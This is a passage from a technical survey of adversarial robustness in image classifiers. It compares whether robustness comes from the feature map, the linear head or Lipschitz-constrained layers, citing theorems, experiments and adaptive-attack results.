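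Their central result, Theorem 4.4, concerns classifiers that are continuous almost everywhere, meaning that almost every input has some distance in feature space within which the prediction stays constant. Such a classifier is strong-robust, according to the theorem, if and only if

d_J(x, x′) < δ_J implies d_φ(x, x′) < δ_φ for all x and x′.

The formula requires inputs that are close in the judge's feature space to be close in the classifier's as well. The paper calls this a "finer topology", but under the standard definition, which it also gives, the formula describes a coarser one. The condition does not involve the head.

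The first of two corollaries is that one unnecessary feature destroys robustness. If the judge uses only x₁ but the classifier uses x₁ and x₂, an attacker can change x₂ to move the input any distance in the classifier's feature space without moving it in the judge's. Wang, Gao and Qi give the example of a spammer who adds words in a font too small to read. They also describe an automated attack that always evaded two PDF classifiers, both of which relied on superficial features such as whether the file had a long comment section. Unnecessary features could also explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another, since networks that learn many more features than the task needs are likely to share some of the unnecessary ones.

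The second corollary is that a classifier is strong-robust if it and the judge have the same finite-dimensional feature space and each measures distance with a norm, even if the norms differ. This holds because any two norms on such a space are equivalent, meaning each is at most a constant times the other.

Together the results give four cases.

| Classifier's features, compared with the judge's | Strong-robust | Can be accurate |
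|---|---|---|
| Some unnecessary, some missing | no | no |
| All the necessary ones and some unnecessary | no | yes |
| Exactly the same | yes | yes |
| Some missing, none unnecessary | yes | no |

The second row is the attractive one, because it explains how a deep network can be very accurate and still be easy to fool.

### Where the argument still needs the head

The "only if" half of Theorem 4.4 is wrong. Its proof assumes that two inputs far apart in feature space must get different predictions, but both can lie far from the hyperplane on the same side. Wang, Gao and Qi mention a classifier that predicts 1 for every input, and call it strong-robust but useless. One way to build it is to put a head with w = 0 and b = 1 on a feature map with many unnecessary features. This classifier violates the theorem's condition, yet no attack can change its prediction. A useful classifier can similarly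 ignore the unnecessary features by giving zero weight only to them. The first corollary therefore needs the further premise that the head uses the extra feature.

The "if" half also relies on an unstated assumption about the head. The proof uses one safe distance δ_φ for all inputs, but continuity almost everywhere only gives each input its own distance, which shrinks to zero as the input approaches the boundary. A strip around the boundary has positive probability even though the boundary itself usually has probability zero. For example, if a single feature has a standard normal distribution and the boundary is at zero, about 8% of inputs lie within 0.1 of it. One δ_φ can work for nearly every input only if nearly every input has a feature-space margin larger than δ_φ, and that depends on where the head puts its hyperplane.

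The same step leads the paper to conclude that a classifier is robust either almost everywhere or almost nowhere. Experiments usually find partial robustness, as Nern and colleagues' experiments did.

The results are also qualitative. They guarantee that suitable distances exist but do not give a radius, and this omission matters for the claim about norms. Because the ℓ2 norm can be √d times the ℓ∞ norm, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, a common choice when pixel values run from 0 to 1, lets an attacker change a CIFAR-10 image by an ℓ2 distance of up to 1.74. The two norms are topologically equivalent, but a classifier could withstand every ℓ2 perturbation of size 8/255 and still fail against ℓ∞ perturbations of size 8/255.

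In exchange, the condition has a property that the margin lacks. An invertible linear change of features does not affect whether suitable distances exist.

### Two kinds of threat

Part of the disagreement with margin-based views comes from different assumptions about the attacker. For example, a classifier might use the score x₁ + 0.01x₂ when the judge uses only x₁. The input (1, 0) then has a score of 1. If a norm limits the perturbation, the unnecessary feature x₂ does almost no harm, since it reduces the ℓ2 distance to the boundary only from 1 to 0.99995. If the attacker may change anything the judge ignores, setting x₂ below −100 changes the prediction. A spammer who can add unlimited invisible text has this kind of freedom. But if x₂ is a pixel that has to stay between 0 and 1, even an attacker with complete control over it can move the score by at most 0.01.

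Many small weights can also be dangerous under a norm limit. If x₂ is replaced by 3,072 unnecessary features, each with weight 0.01, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker lower the score by 0.96, nearly all of it, through these features alone. An ℓ2 budget of the same size allows a change of only 0.017. This example is the best quantitative case for worrying about unnecessary features, and it contradicts the claim that the norm does not matter.

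Wang, Gao and Qi observe that most earlier work in effect treats a norm on the input as the judge's distance. Under that assumption, their condition does almost nothing to separate fragile networks from robust ones, because any feature map with a finite Lipschitz constant sends close inputs to close features. The networks differ in how far the features move for a given perturbation. The paper explains why real networks fail in similar terms. It describes the inputs whose features lie within a fixed distance of a given point as an ellipsoid that is extremely thin in some directions, and adversarial perturbations follow those directions. A defender of margins and Lipschitz constants could accept that description unchanged.

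The two threats may be less separate in practice than in theory. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) compares image encoders, which are networks used as feature maps, before and after adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The encoders included versions of CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. Although the training limited perturbations by a norm, it made distances between CLIP features agree better with human judgements of which images look alike, by 3 to 7% on unperturbed images.

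### New heads on frozen features

Transfer learning offers a more direct test. In linear probing, a developer freezes an already trained feature map and trains only a new linear head for a new task. If the feature map decides robustness, a robust feature map should make the new classifier robust even though the head is trained without adversarial examples.

Nern and colleagues prove a bound on how much robustness can be lost this way. Let A be the average, over n test inputs, of the largest displacement D(ε) that an allowed perturbation can cause in the features. They call A the adversarial sensitivity. Their Theorem 1 states that, with probability at least 1 − ρ over the draw of the test inputs,

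(expected loss under attack) − (expected loss) ≤ C₁ L(W) A + C₂ √(ln(2/ρ)/2n).

C₁ is a Lipschitz constant of the loss as a function of the scores, C₂ is the largest value the loss can take, and L(W) measures the size of the head. For cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, C₁ is 2 when changes in the scores are measured in the ℓ∞ norm, and L(W) is then the length of the longest row of W. The proof multiplies three limits: the features move by at most D(ε), each score changes by at most that distance times the length of its row of W, and the loss changes by at most twice the largest change in a score. The last term covers the error from using a finite sample, and is 0.014C₂ for 10,000 test inputs and ρ = 0.05.

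If both sides refer to the same test inputs, the sampling term disappears and the bound becomes

(increase in average loss) / (2 × longest row of W) ≤ A.

Nern and colleagues tested this with two adversarially trained feature maps, one trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and the other on ImageNet, a much larger set of bigger photographs in 1,000 classes. They used ordinary training to fit new heads for CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing) and Intel Image (photographs of six kinds of scenery). The attacks used ℓ∞ budgets of 8/255 for the CIFAR-100 features and 1/255 for the ImageNet features. The table's last column gives the share of test images that met the certificate's condition, which is that D(ε) is below the feature-space margin.

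| Features from | New task | Scaled increase in loss | Bound A | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Met the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.08 | 0.98 | 70.9% | 42.2% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 0.09 | 2.11 | 84% | 56.2% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 0.08 | 1.05 | 78.5% | 56.8% | 26.3% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 1.11 | 15.7 | 92% | 16% | 0.1% |
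| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 2.33 | 53.2 | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| ImageNet | Intel Image | 0.05 | 2.75 | 91.2% | 85.3% | 56.2% |

The bound held in all six cases, but it was 12 to 55 times as large as the scaled increase in loss. The last column is an estimate, not a certified accuracy, because D(ε) was estimated with an attack.

The first three rows support the view because heads with no adversarial training kept 60 to 72% of their accuracy under attack. However, these rows include no comparison with ordinary features. Nern and colleagues made that comparison in a separate experiment on dSprites, a collection of simple computer-drawn shapes. They trained the same architecture to estimate a shape's orientation, once normally and once adversarially, and then fitted linear heads to estimate the shape's size, orientation or position. With an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, the scaled increase in error was between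 1.20 and 3.32 for the ordinary features and at most 0.10 for the adversarially trained ones. The ordinary features had an adversarial sensitivity of 23.8, compared with 2.29 for the adversarially trained ones.

They also found that penalising large weights in the head reduced how much attacks increased the loss. For CIFAR-10 on the CIFAR-100 features, the increase fell from 0.74 to 0.46. This is weaker evidence about the head than it looks, because halving every weight and bias halves all the scores and usually changes the loss, but leaves every predicted class unchanged, with or without an attack.

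### When robust features meet unfamiliar images

With ImageNet features, almost no test image from CIFAR-10 or Fashion-MNIST met the condition, and accuracy under attack fell to 16% on CIFAR-10 and zero on Fashion-MNIST. The heads were accurate on unperturbed images, so the features separated the classes. But the features' sensitivity was 15.7 on CIFAR-10 and 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 1.27 on ImageNet images. Adversarial training had made the feature map stable near the kind of image it was trained on, and it was much less stable elsewhere.

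Nern and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the datasets. They had to enlarge CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side and Fashion-MNIST images from 28, both to 256, which creates blocks of identical pixels that ordinary photographs do not contain. Robustness carried over well to Intel Image, which consists of larger photographs. Adding noise or blur to CIFAR-100 images produced a milder version of the same effect. Under the strongest blur, sensitivity rose from 0.835 to 1.195 and accuracy under attack fell from 46.8% to 35.5%.

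Enlarging the CIFAR-10 images less, to only 128 pixels a side, raised accuracy under attack from 16% to 57%. This gain did not come about in the way the theory predicts, since sensitivity fell only from 15.7 to 12.7 and the share meeting the condition was still just 0.2%. The average displacement of the features therefore misses much of what determines robustness, probably in part because it ignores the direction in which the features move.

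Fine-tuning, which continues training the feature map together with the head, can reduce or restore robustness. Ordinary fine-tuning of the CIFAR-100 features on CIFAR-10 raised accuracy from 70.9% to 94.2% but reduced accuracy under attack from 42.2% to 3.9%. Starting from the ImageNet features, it raised accuracy under attack from 15.8% to 38.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 0% to 63.5% on Fashion-MNIST. Freezing a robust feature map preserves its robustness only if the new images resemble those the map was trained on.

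### Why adversarial pretraining can carry over

*Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (Xing, Lin and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation for why robustness can pass to a new head. In the paper's model, each image is a noisy mixture of about k out of d underlying features. The network has one hidden layer, and each hidden unit stays off unless its input is strong enough.

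Ordinary training has many equally good solutions, including some in which one unit responds to several features. Suppose a unit responds to both stripes and whiskers. An image with stripes activates it, and an attacker can then change the output by adding a faint trace of whiskers. A unit that responds only to whiskers stays off for this image, because the trace is too weak to activate it. Adversarial training favours units that respond to a single feature, an effect known as feature purification. When every unit is pure, the attacker can exploit only the k features present in the image, and the loss increases by order ε√k. If each unit mixes up to m features, the increase can be of order ε√(mk).

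On new tasks, a head with ordinary training also has an increase of only order ε√k, provided that every hidden unit is pure. This condition is demanding, because adversarial pretraining is guaranteed only to make all but a vanishing fraction of the units pure. Some solutions of ordinary pretraining lead to a much larger increase, but the theorem does not show that all of them do. The argument covers only perturbations too small to switch units on or off.

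Xing and colleagues then trained features and heads separately on CIFAR-10, each with and without adversarial training, and attacked the resulting classifiers with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The table gives accuracy under attack, then ordinary accuracy.

| | Ordinary head | Adversarially trained head |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary features | 0.1% / 95.5% | 10.9% / 47.7% |
| Adversarially trained features | 42.9% / 84.7% | 48.4% / 83.6% |

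This experiment is the clearest evidence for the view. Changing the features added 42.8 percentage points when the head was ordinary. Changing the head added 10.8 points on ordinary features and 5.5 on adversarially trained ones. Even the 10.9% is barely above the 10% that a classifier would score under any attack by always predicting the same class, since CIFAR-10 has ten classes of equal size. However, the features and heads came from the same dataset, so the experiment doesn't test transfer to a new task.

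### Evidence from more recent encoders

*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) compared eight encoders with the same architecture. All were trained on ImageNet without adversarial training, seven of them without labels. The study measured the share of accuracy each encoder lost under attack, first on ImageNet and then with new linear heads on other datasets. Ranking the encoders by this loss gave almost the same order in both cases, with a rank correlation of 0.93. The comparison covers only eight encoders. All of them lost between 46% and 57% of their accuracy on ImageNet, so the result concerns differences between fragile encoders.

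After fine-tuning, the correlation fell to 0.12 for attacks tailored to each image but stayed at 0.88 for a single perturbation applied to every image. When frozen encoders were combined with larger task-specific modules for outlining objects, attacks reduced the score by about three-quarters for every encoder. Çağatan and colleagues suspect that these attacks mostly exploit the added modules.

They also tried to determine how much the encoder and the head each contribute to the lack of robustness by dividing the size of the change in the scores by the size of the change in the features. The ratio cannot show this, because it depends on how the features are scaled.

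CLIP allows a test in which the new head is not trained. A user writes a caption for each new category, and CLIP's text encoder turns the captions into vectors that serve as the rows of W. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) follows the usual design of training CLIP on perturbed ImageNet images and testing it on 14 other datasets. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) instead trains on perturbed images from the web and their captions. Its version of a mid-sized CLIP model averaged 56.07% accuracy over 14 datasets without an attack and 33.62% under a strong standard set of attacks. The robustness carried over to heads made from text, but the perturbation budget was only 1/255, an eighth of the usual one for CIFAR-10.

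Similar differences appear when the head is a whole language model. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) connects language models to various frozen image encoders. On one benchmark, the score of the model with the standard CLIP encoder fell from 75.46 to 28.4 under an ℓ∞ attack of 4/255, while the score of the model with the best adversarially trained encoder fell from 72.38 to 57.82. The encoders also differ in size, so adversarial training may not explain the whole gap. This dependence on the encoder is inconvenient for developers. *Dithering Defense* (2026) points out that the vision-language model PaliGemma keeps its image encoder frozen, and that training the encoder adversarially would mean retraining the entire model.

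### Two results that give the head a larger part

The initial head can influence the features that fine-tuning produces. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) examines a method that first trains a linear head adversarially on frozen features and then fine-tunes the whole network adversarially. On Stanford Dogs, a set of photographs of dog breeds, starting from the robust head improved robustness by an average of 23.64% at the smaller of two attack budgets and 11.70% at the larger. Two networks with the same pretrained features can therefore end up with very different robustness because of the head they started from. Since fine-tuning also changes the features, this result does not show that a good head can make a network with bad features robust.

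*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) studies a simplified version of the transformer, the architecture behind language models. The model reads N unperturbed labelled examples of a new task and then classifies a new input without changing its parameters. Kumano proves that suitable parameters bring the error under ℓ2 attack to within order 1/N of the lowest that any classifier could achieve, and that adversarial pretraining over many tasks finds such parameters. Standard pretraining does not find such parameters, even with unlimited data.

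This looks like more evidence that robustness comes from pretrained features, but the common form suggests a different reading. Once the examples are fixed, the score is a linear function of the new input. The feature map is therefore the identity, and pretraining has taught the model how to compute a robust w from clean examples. If the two classes have means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ, the best weights without an attack are Σ⁻¹μ. For an ℓ2 budget r, the best weights are

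w = (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, with τ chosen so that τ‖w‖ = r.

Suppose μ = (1, 0.1) and the two coordinates are independent with variances 1 and 0.01. Without an attack, the best weights are proportional to (1, 10), because the second coordinate has a small mean but an even smaller variance. With an attack budget of 0.129, the best weights are proportional to (1, 1). The attack raises the error from 8% to 31% for the first set of weights, and from 14% to 18% for the second. Both classifiers use the same two features, so the differences in error between them come entirely from the head.

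## The view that the linear function can be trained for robustness

With the feature map fixed, the only way to make a classifier more robust is to choose a better w and b. Some researchers treat robustness mainly as a matter of this choice. Exact results support them for linear models, where the attacker's problem has a simple solution that can be put directly into the training loss. Redesigning the head of a deep network has worked less well, and stronger attacks defeated two designs that had seemed very robust.

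### The attacker's best move against a linear model

Take φ(x) = x and a label y of +1 or −1, and let s = y(w·x + b), which is positive when the prediction is right. A perturbation δ changes s by y(w·δ). If the attacker's budget is ε, the definition of the dual norm gives the largest possible decrease, so the worst value of s is

s − ε‖w‖\*,

where ‖w‖\* is the dual norm of w. For an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker reaches this value by moving every coordinate by ε against the sign of its weight, so that δ = −yε sign(w). For an ℓ2 budget, the best perturbation is −yεw/‖w‖. Neither depends on x, so one perturbation is the worst for every example with the same label.

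In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy used this result to argue that a linear model can be fragile simply because it has many inputs. If the model has n weights of average size a, an ℓ∞ attack lowers s by εan, which grows with n even though no coordinate moves by more than ε. They trained a logistic regression to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, where each image has 784 pixels. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when the attacker could change each pixel by a quarter of its range.

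The logistic and hinge losses never increase as s increases, so the perturbation that minimises s also maximises the loss. The worst-case losses are therefore

ln(1 + e^(−s + ε‖w‖\*)) for logistic regression, and

max(0, 1 − s + ε‖w‖\*) for the support vector machine.

In *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (2024), Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues state the result for any norm and any smooth convex loss that never increases with s. The training problem stays convex, so any local minimum is global. They note that an ℓ∞ budget has a similar effect to the lasso, a method that sets many weights to exactly zero, while an ℓ2 budget acts more like a penalty on the squared length of w. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) derives a similar dual-norm formula for models that predict a number instead of a class.

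With more than two classes, the same calculation works for each pair, with W_y − W_j in place of w. But one perturbation is rarely the worst case for every pair at once, so inserting each pair's worst case into the softmax loss gives only an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

### A penalty inside the loss and a penalty outside it

Ordinary regularisation adds a term such as λ‖w‖\* to the total loss, regardless of how well the model classifies each example. Adversarial training puts the penalty inside each example's loss, where its effect depends on s. The table shows how much the loss of one example rises when ε‖w‖\* = 1. A penalty of the same size outside the example's loss would add 1 in every row.

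| s without an attack | Rise in logistic loss | Rise in hinge loss |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 1 |
| −1 | 0.81 | 1 |

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that the inside penalty can disappear once the model makes confident predictions, and that the ordinary penalty is more pessimistic. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, object that the inside penalty disappears only for small budgets. For ℓ2 attacks they write the worst value of s as ‖w‖(d − ε), where d is the signed distance from x to the boundary, negative on the wrong side. Adversarial training in effect subtracts ε from every example's d, whereas an outside penalty changes the scale on which the loss measures distance. If many examples lie within ε of the boundary, the inside penalty stays active, as Galloway and colleagues observed on the 3s and 7s.

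If some hyperplane instead keeps every example more than ε away, lengthening w drives every worst-case loss towards zero, so only the direction of w matters. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) defines the robust maximum-margin direction as the one with the widest ℓ2 margin on an enlarged dataset that contains every allowed perturbation of every example. Suppose the training set has (2, 1) in class +1 and (−2, −1) in class −1. Without an attack, the best direction is (2, 1). With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 it is (3, 1), and with a budget of 1 it is (1, 0), because the attacker can reduce the second coordinate to zero.

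In this separable case, an ℓ2 budget of ε reduces every example's margin by the same ε, so it doesn't change which hyperplane has the widest margin. A support vector machine is already trained to find that hyperplane.

The two kinds of penalty can be compared directly on the 3s and 7s. The attack is the exact ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.25, and all rows but the first come from Galloway and colleagues.

| Training | Error without attack | Error under attack |
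|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.6% | 99% |
| ℓ2 penalty, starting from the difference of the class averages | 4% | 59% |
| ℓ1 penalty, from a random start | about 4% | 43% |
| Adversarial training | about 4% | about 29% |

Adversarial training did best in this comparison, but Galloway and colleagues prefer the ℓ2 penalty because an attacker who sets a few well-chosen pixels to 1 can lower the adversarially trained model's accuracy to chance, while the model with the ℓ2 penalty stays reasonably accurate under both attacks. The dual norm explains this weakness. Training against an ℓ∞ attacker keeps the sum of the absolute weights small, but a few weights can still be large, and an attacker with free control over a few pixels can exploit them.

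### When a regularised support vector machine is a robust one

The ordinary penalty also has an exact interpretation as protection against an attacker, although a much weaker one. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, consider an attacker who moves the training examples by δ₁, …, δ_n, subject to a total budget Σ‖δ_i‖ ≤ c. If no hyperplane separates the two classes, the largest hinge loss this attacker can cause is

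c‖w‖\* + Σ max(0, 1 − y_i(w·x_i + b)).

This holds for every w and b, so minimising the worst-case loss gives the same classifier as minimising the regularised loss.

The proof uses the fact that the hinge loss increases by at most 1 for each unit by which s falls, so moving the examples a total distance of c can add at most c‖w‖\*. Since the classes are not separable, the classifier gets at least one training example wrong. The hinge loss on that example increases by exactly 1 for each unit by which s falls, so the attacker can add the full c‖w‖\* by moving that example alone a distance of c. If the classes are separable, there may be no such example, and the regularised loss is only an upper bound.

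This guarantee is weak because all the training examples share one budget. With 10,000 examples and c = 1, the attacker can move one example by 1, or all of them by 0.0001 each. An adversary who alters inputs after training has a separate budget ε for each one. A penalty of nε‖w‖\* outside the loss is large enough to cover that case, but Xu and colleagues consider it overly conservative. Their concern is partly with noise, which rarely pushes every example in its worst direction. For deliberate attacks on individual inputs, a separate budget is the appropriate assumption, and it puts the penalty back inside the loss.

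The theorem also uses ‖w‖\*, whereas the usual SVM penalises the squared length. Xu and colleagues note that the two versions are equivalent once the penalty is reweighted. For ℓ2, comparing the gradients shows that a trained SVM with penalty λ‖w‖² corresponds to a total budget of c = 2λ‖w‖. The budget therefore depends on the w that training finds, so the user cannot calculate it from λ alone before training.

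A classifier can have both penalties. Wu, Hu and Gu (2021), in *Fast and Scalable Adversarial Training of Kernel SVM via Doubly Stochastic Gradients*, minimise

½‖w‖² + (C/n) Σ max(0, 1 − s_i + ε′‖w‖),

where C sets the weight of the loss and ε′ bounds the displacement of the features. Xu and colleagues' theorem likewise has a version for kernel machines, with the disturbances acting on the features.

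### Class centres placed as far apart as possible

For a deep network, a designer can also choose the head first and train the features to suit it. *Max-Mahalanobis Linear Discriminant Analysis Networks* (Pang, Du and Zhu, 2018) starts from an idealised case in which the features of class i are normally distributed around a centre μ_i, with the same spread in every direction. When the classes are equally common, linear discriminant analysis predicts the class whose centre is nearest to φ(x). If all the centres have the same length, this is the class with the largest μ_i·φ(x), so the rule is a linear head whose rows are the centres.

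If Δ is the distance between two centres, in units of the spread, the average distance from an example of one class to the boundary with the other is

√(2/π) e^(−Δ²/8) + (Δ/2) P(|Z| < Δ/2),

where Z is a standard normal variable. This is close to Δ/2 when Δ is large. At Δ = 0 it equals 0.80, although the classifier can then do no better than guess, because the formula counts the distance of misclassified examples too.

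Pang, Du and Zhu measure robustness by the smallest average distance over all pairs of classes, and approximate it by half the smallest distance between centres. For L classes whose centres average to zero and have squared length at most C, they prove that this half-distance is at most

√(LC / (2(L − 1))).

The centres reach the bound only when they form a regular simplex, which is an equilateral triangle for three classes and a regular tetrahedron for four. With ten classes and the paper's value of C = 100, neighbouring centres are 14.9 apart, and half that distance is 7.45. The optimality claim applies to this distance in feature space, under the normal assumption and with C fixed.

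The centres are computed in advance and stay fixed while φ is trained with the usual cross-entropy loss. On CIFAR-10 the network's accuracy without an attack was 92.0%, compared with 92.9% for the same architecture with an ordinary head. The paper also reported accuracies under iterative attacks, which take several gradient steps, with pixel values spanning a range of 1. An untargeted attack is meant to make the correct class less likely, and a targeted attack is meant to make one chosen wrong class more likely.

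| Head | Untargeted, ε = 0.04 | Untargeted, ε = 0.20 | Targeted, ε = 0.04 | Targeted, ε = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.5% | 4.2% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Fixed centres | 91.2% | 89.7% | 70.0% | 31.2% |

### What stronger attacks found

In the same paper, a slower attack that searches for the smallest successful perturbation fooled both networks on nearly every image. Against the network with fixed centres, it needed a root-mean-square change of only 2.80 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, about 1% of the range. The untargeted attack in the table could change every pixel by 20% of the range and still failed on most images, which suggests that it was searching badly.

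The size of the scores is a probable cause. For features at their class's centre, the correct score exceeds every other score by 100 + 100/9, or about 111. The softmax then gives each wrong class a probability of about e^(−111), which standard single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss also becomes zero, so an untargeted attack has no direction to follow. A targeted attack still has one because the loss for its target class has a large gradient, and the targeted attacks did more damage.

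Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) retested the network a year later in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*. A targeted attack with ten steps and a budget of 8/255 reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 1% or less. An untargeted attack with 50 steps reduced accuracy to 9.7%, compared with 3.6% for the ordinary head.

The same paper proposed replacing cross-entropy, which depends only on differences between scores and so doesn't force the features to gather around the centres as the normal assumption requires. The new loss, ½‖φ(x) − μ_y‖², pulls the features towards the centres directly. Under attacks adapted to this loss, the network trained with it kept 24.8% accuracy after 50 untargeted steps.

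*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) overturned this result too. It chose the new network to represent defences that change the training loss. The network's largest score was usually near 0 and the others near −200. Dividing all the scores by a constant, which changes no prediction, reduced accuracy under attack from 24% to 18%, so part of the apparent robustness came from numerical problems in the attack. The final attack ignored the softmax and moved the features towards the centre of each wrong class in turn. It reduced accuracy to below 0.5% at a budget of 0.031.

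Fixed centres may still add some robustness when the whole network is adversarially trained. In Pang, Xu and colleagues' tests, adversarial training with fixed centres kept 55.0% accuracy under the 50-step attack, compared with 53.9% with an ordinary head. When the training used targeted attacks instead, the figures were 53.5% and 47.8%. But these numbers come from the same kind of attack that had made the network without adversarial training look more robust than it was.

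### Minimum and average margin

Another approach keeps the head trainable and changes which margins training is meant to increase. Wu and Yu distinguish the minimum margin (the distance from the boundary to the closest training example) from the average margin (the mean distance over all examples). A support vector machine maximises the minimum margin on separable data. Ordinary logistic regression does the same in the long run, since Soudry, Hoffer and Srebro proved that gradient descent on almost any separable dataset turns w towards the SVM's direction.

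The two margins can conflict. Suppose class +1 has nine examples at (4, 0) and one at (0.6, 0.8), and class −1 consists of the negatives of these ten points.

| Direction of w | Minimum margin | Average margin | Robust at ε = 0.8 | Robust at ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 2.26 | 100% | 0% |
| (1, 0) | 0.6 | 3.66 | 90% | 90% |

The first direction maximises the minimum margin, and it does so by bringing the nine easy examples closer to the boundary.

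Wu and Yu found this pattern in a logistic regression that distinguishes 0s from 1s in MNIST. The minimum margin continued to grow towards the SVM's, while the average margin fell sharply in the first few passes through the data and kept falling after the training error reached zero. The average margin also fell on test images. They found the same tendency in several neural networks, though those margins were estimates.

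They conclude that the average margin is the better guide to robustness. The example gives only partial support to this, since the better classifier depends on the budget. A few examples very far from the boundary can also raise the average without raising robust accuracy. The method Wu and Yu propose allows for this problem by rewarding the margins of correctly classified examples only up to a cap τ. For a linear classifier it minimises, over all w of length 1,

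Σ loss(s_i) − λ Σ min(max(s_i, 0), τ).

For a deep network, the reward applies to the margin in feature space.

### Why a large feature-space margin is not enough

Rescaling the features can enlarge the feature-space margin without making a classifier more robust, and this is also true of networks with fixed centres. Raising C from 100 to 10,000 makes the distances between their centres ten times as large, and a feature map can match this by multiplying all its outputs by ten.

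When Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks against fixed-size perturbations of the hidden layers, those with unbounded hidden units learned to produce very large activations, which made the perturbations small by comparison. They concluded that perturbing the input was usually better.

The successful attack on fixed centres shows how far features can move. Features at their centre are at least 7.45 from any boundary, while an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 changes a CIFAR-10 image by an ℓ2 distance of at most 1.72. If an image's features started at the centre, a successful attack therefore moved them more than four times as far as it moved the image.

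A large margin therefore helps only if something limits this displacement. Wu and Yu's penalty on the Lipschitz constant limits it by keeping each layer's weight matrix close to orthogonal. The table shows how much each part contributes to the accuracy of their fully connected networks under ℓ2 attacks.

| Training | MNIST, ε = 2 | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.1% | 10.0% |
| Orthogonality penalty only | 34.1% | 32.6% |
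| Orthogonality penalty and margin reward | 38.4% | 35.7% |

Nearly nine-tenths of the improvement came from the penalty that limits how far the features can move. The corresponding results for a convolutional network on MNIST are harder to trust, because the attack probably failed. With ordinary training, the network appeared to keep 87.5% accuracy at ε = 2, as much as a different convolutional network did after adversarial training.

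## The view that the feature map should have bounded sensitivity by design

Wu and Yu's penalty encouraged a low Lipschitz constant but did not guarantee one. Other researchers design the network so that its Lipschitz constant cannot exceed a chosen value, usually 1. The certified radius then follows from the network's output scores, so a certificate takes no more computation than a prediction. A network constrained this way can represent fewer functions and usually makes more mistakes on unperturbed inputs.

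### Layers that never stretch

A network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' spectral norms, so it is at most 1 if no weight matrix has a spectral norm above 1. Such a network is called 1-Lipschitz.

Dividing each matrix by its spectral norm is enough to achieve this, but the resulting matrices may shrink most directions. If ten layers in a row halve the same direction, differences between inputs along it reach the scores about a thousand times smaller, and the margins suffer. Most designs therefore use orthogonal matrices, which satisfy WᵀW = I and preserve every length:

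‖Wx‖² = xᵀWᵀWx = ‖x‖².

A fixed constant also prevents a network from gaining margin just by rescaling its features.

### Three ways to impose the bound

The simplest method adds a penalty to the training loss. Brau and colleagues trace it to the Parseval networks of Cisse and colleagues (2017), which penalise each weight matrix by (β/2)‖WᵀW − I‖², where the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. With β = ½, a gradient step of size ½ on this penalty replaces W by

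W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)).

Each singular value s of W then becomes s(1 + ½(1 − s²)). A singular value of 0.8 rises to 0.944, then 0.995, then 0.99997. During training, each update to reduce the loss on the data moves W away from orthogonality, and there is time for only a few corrections before the next update. The final matrix is therefore only approximately orthogonal, so a certificate has to use its actual norm.

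Parameterisation removes this gap by training an unconstrained matrix V and computing an orthogonal W from it. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, use the formula

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

If V is the single column (1, 2), then VᵀV = 5 and W has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6). Both rows have length 1 and they are perpendicular, as they would be for any other nonzero column V. The formula produces only symmetric matrices, so in two dimensions it can give a reflection but not a quarter turn. Two stacked layers can give a quarter turn, because two reflections can combine into a rotation.

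Image classifiers mostly use convolutions, which apply one small filter at every position in the image. A Fourier transform turns a convolution that wraps around the image's edges into a separate matrix multiplication for each frequency, and Lai and colleagues apply their formula to each of these matrices. Some earlier parameterisations rely on approximations that can break the guarantee. One, SOC, cuts off an infinite series, and Lai and colleagues cite evidence that its layers can have a constant above 1. Another, LOT, computes a matrix square root by iteration, and lost orthogonality in Lai and colleagues' tests when training began from a common choice of random weights.

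The remaining method starts with an orthogonal W and changes the training algorithm so that W stays orthogonal. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to W, and let η be the step size. The basic update is

W → W exp(−ηA), with A = ½(WᵀG − GᵀW).

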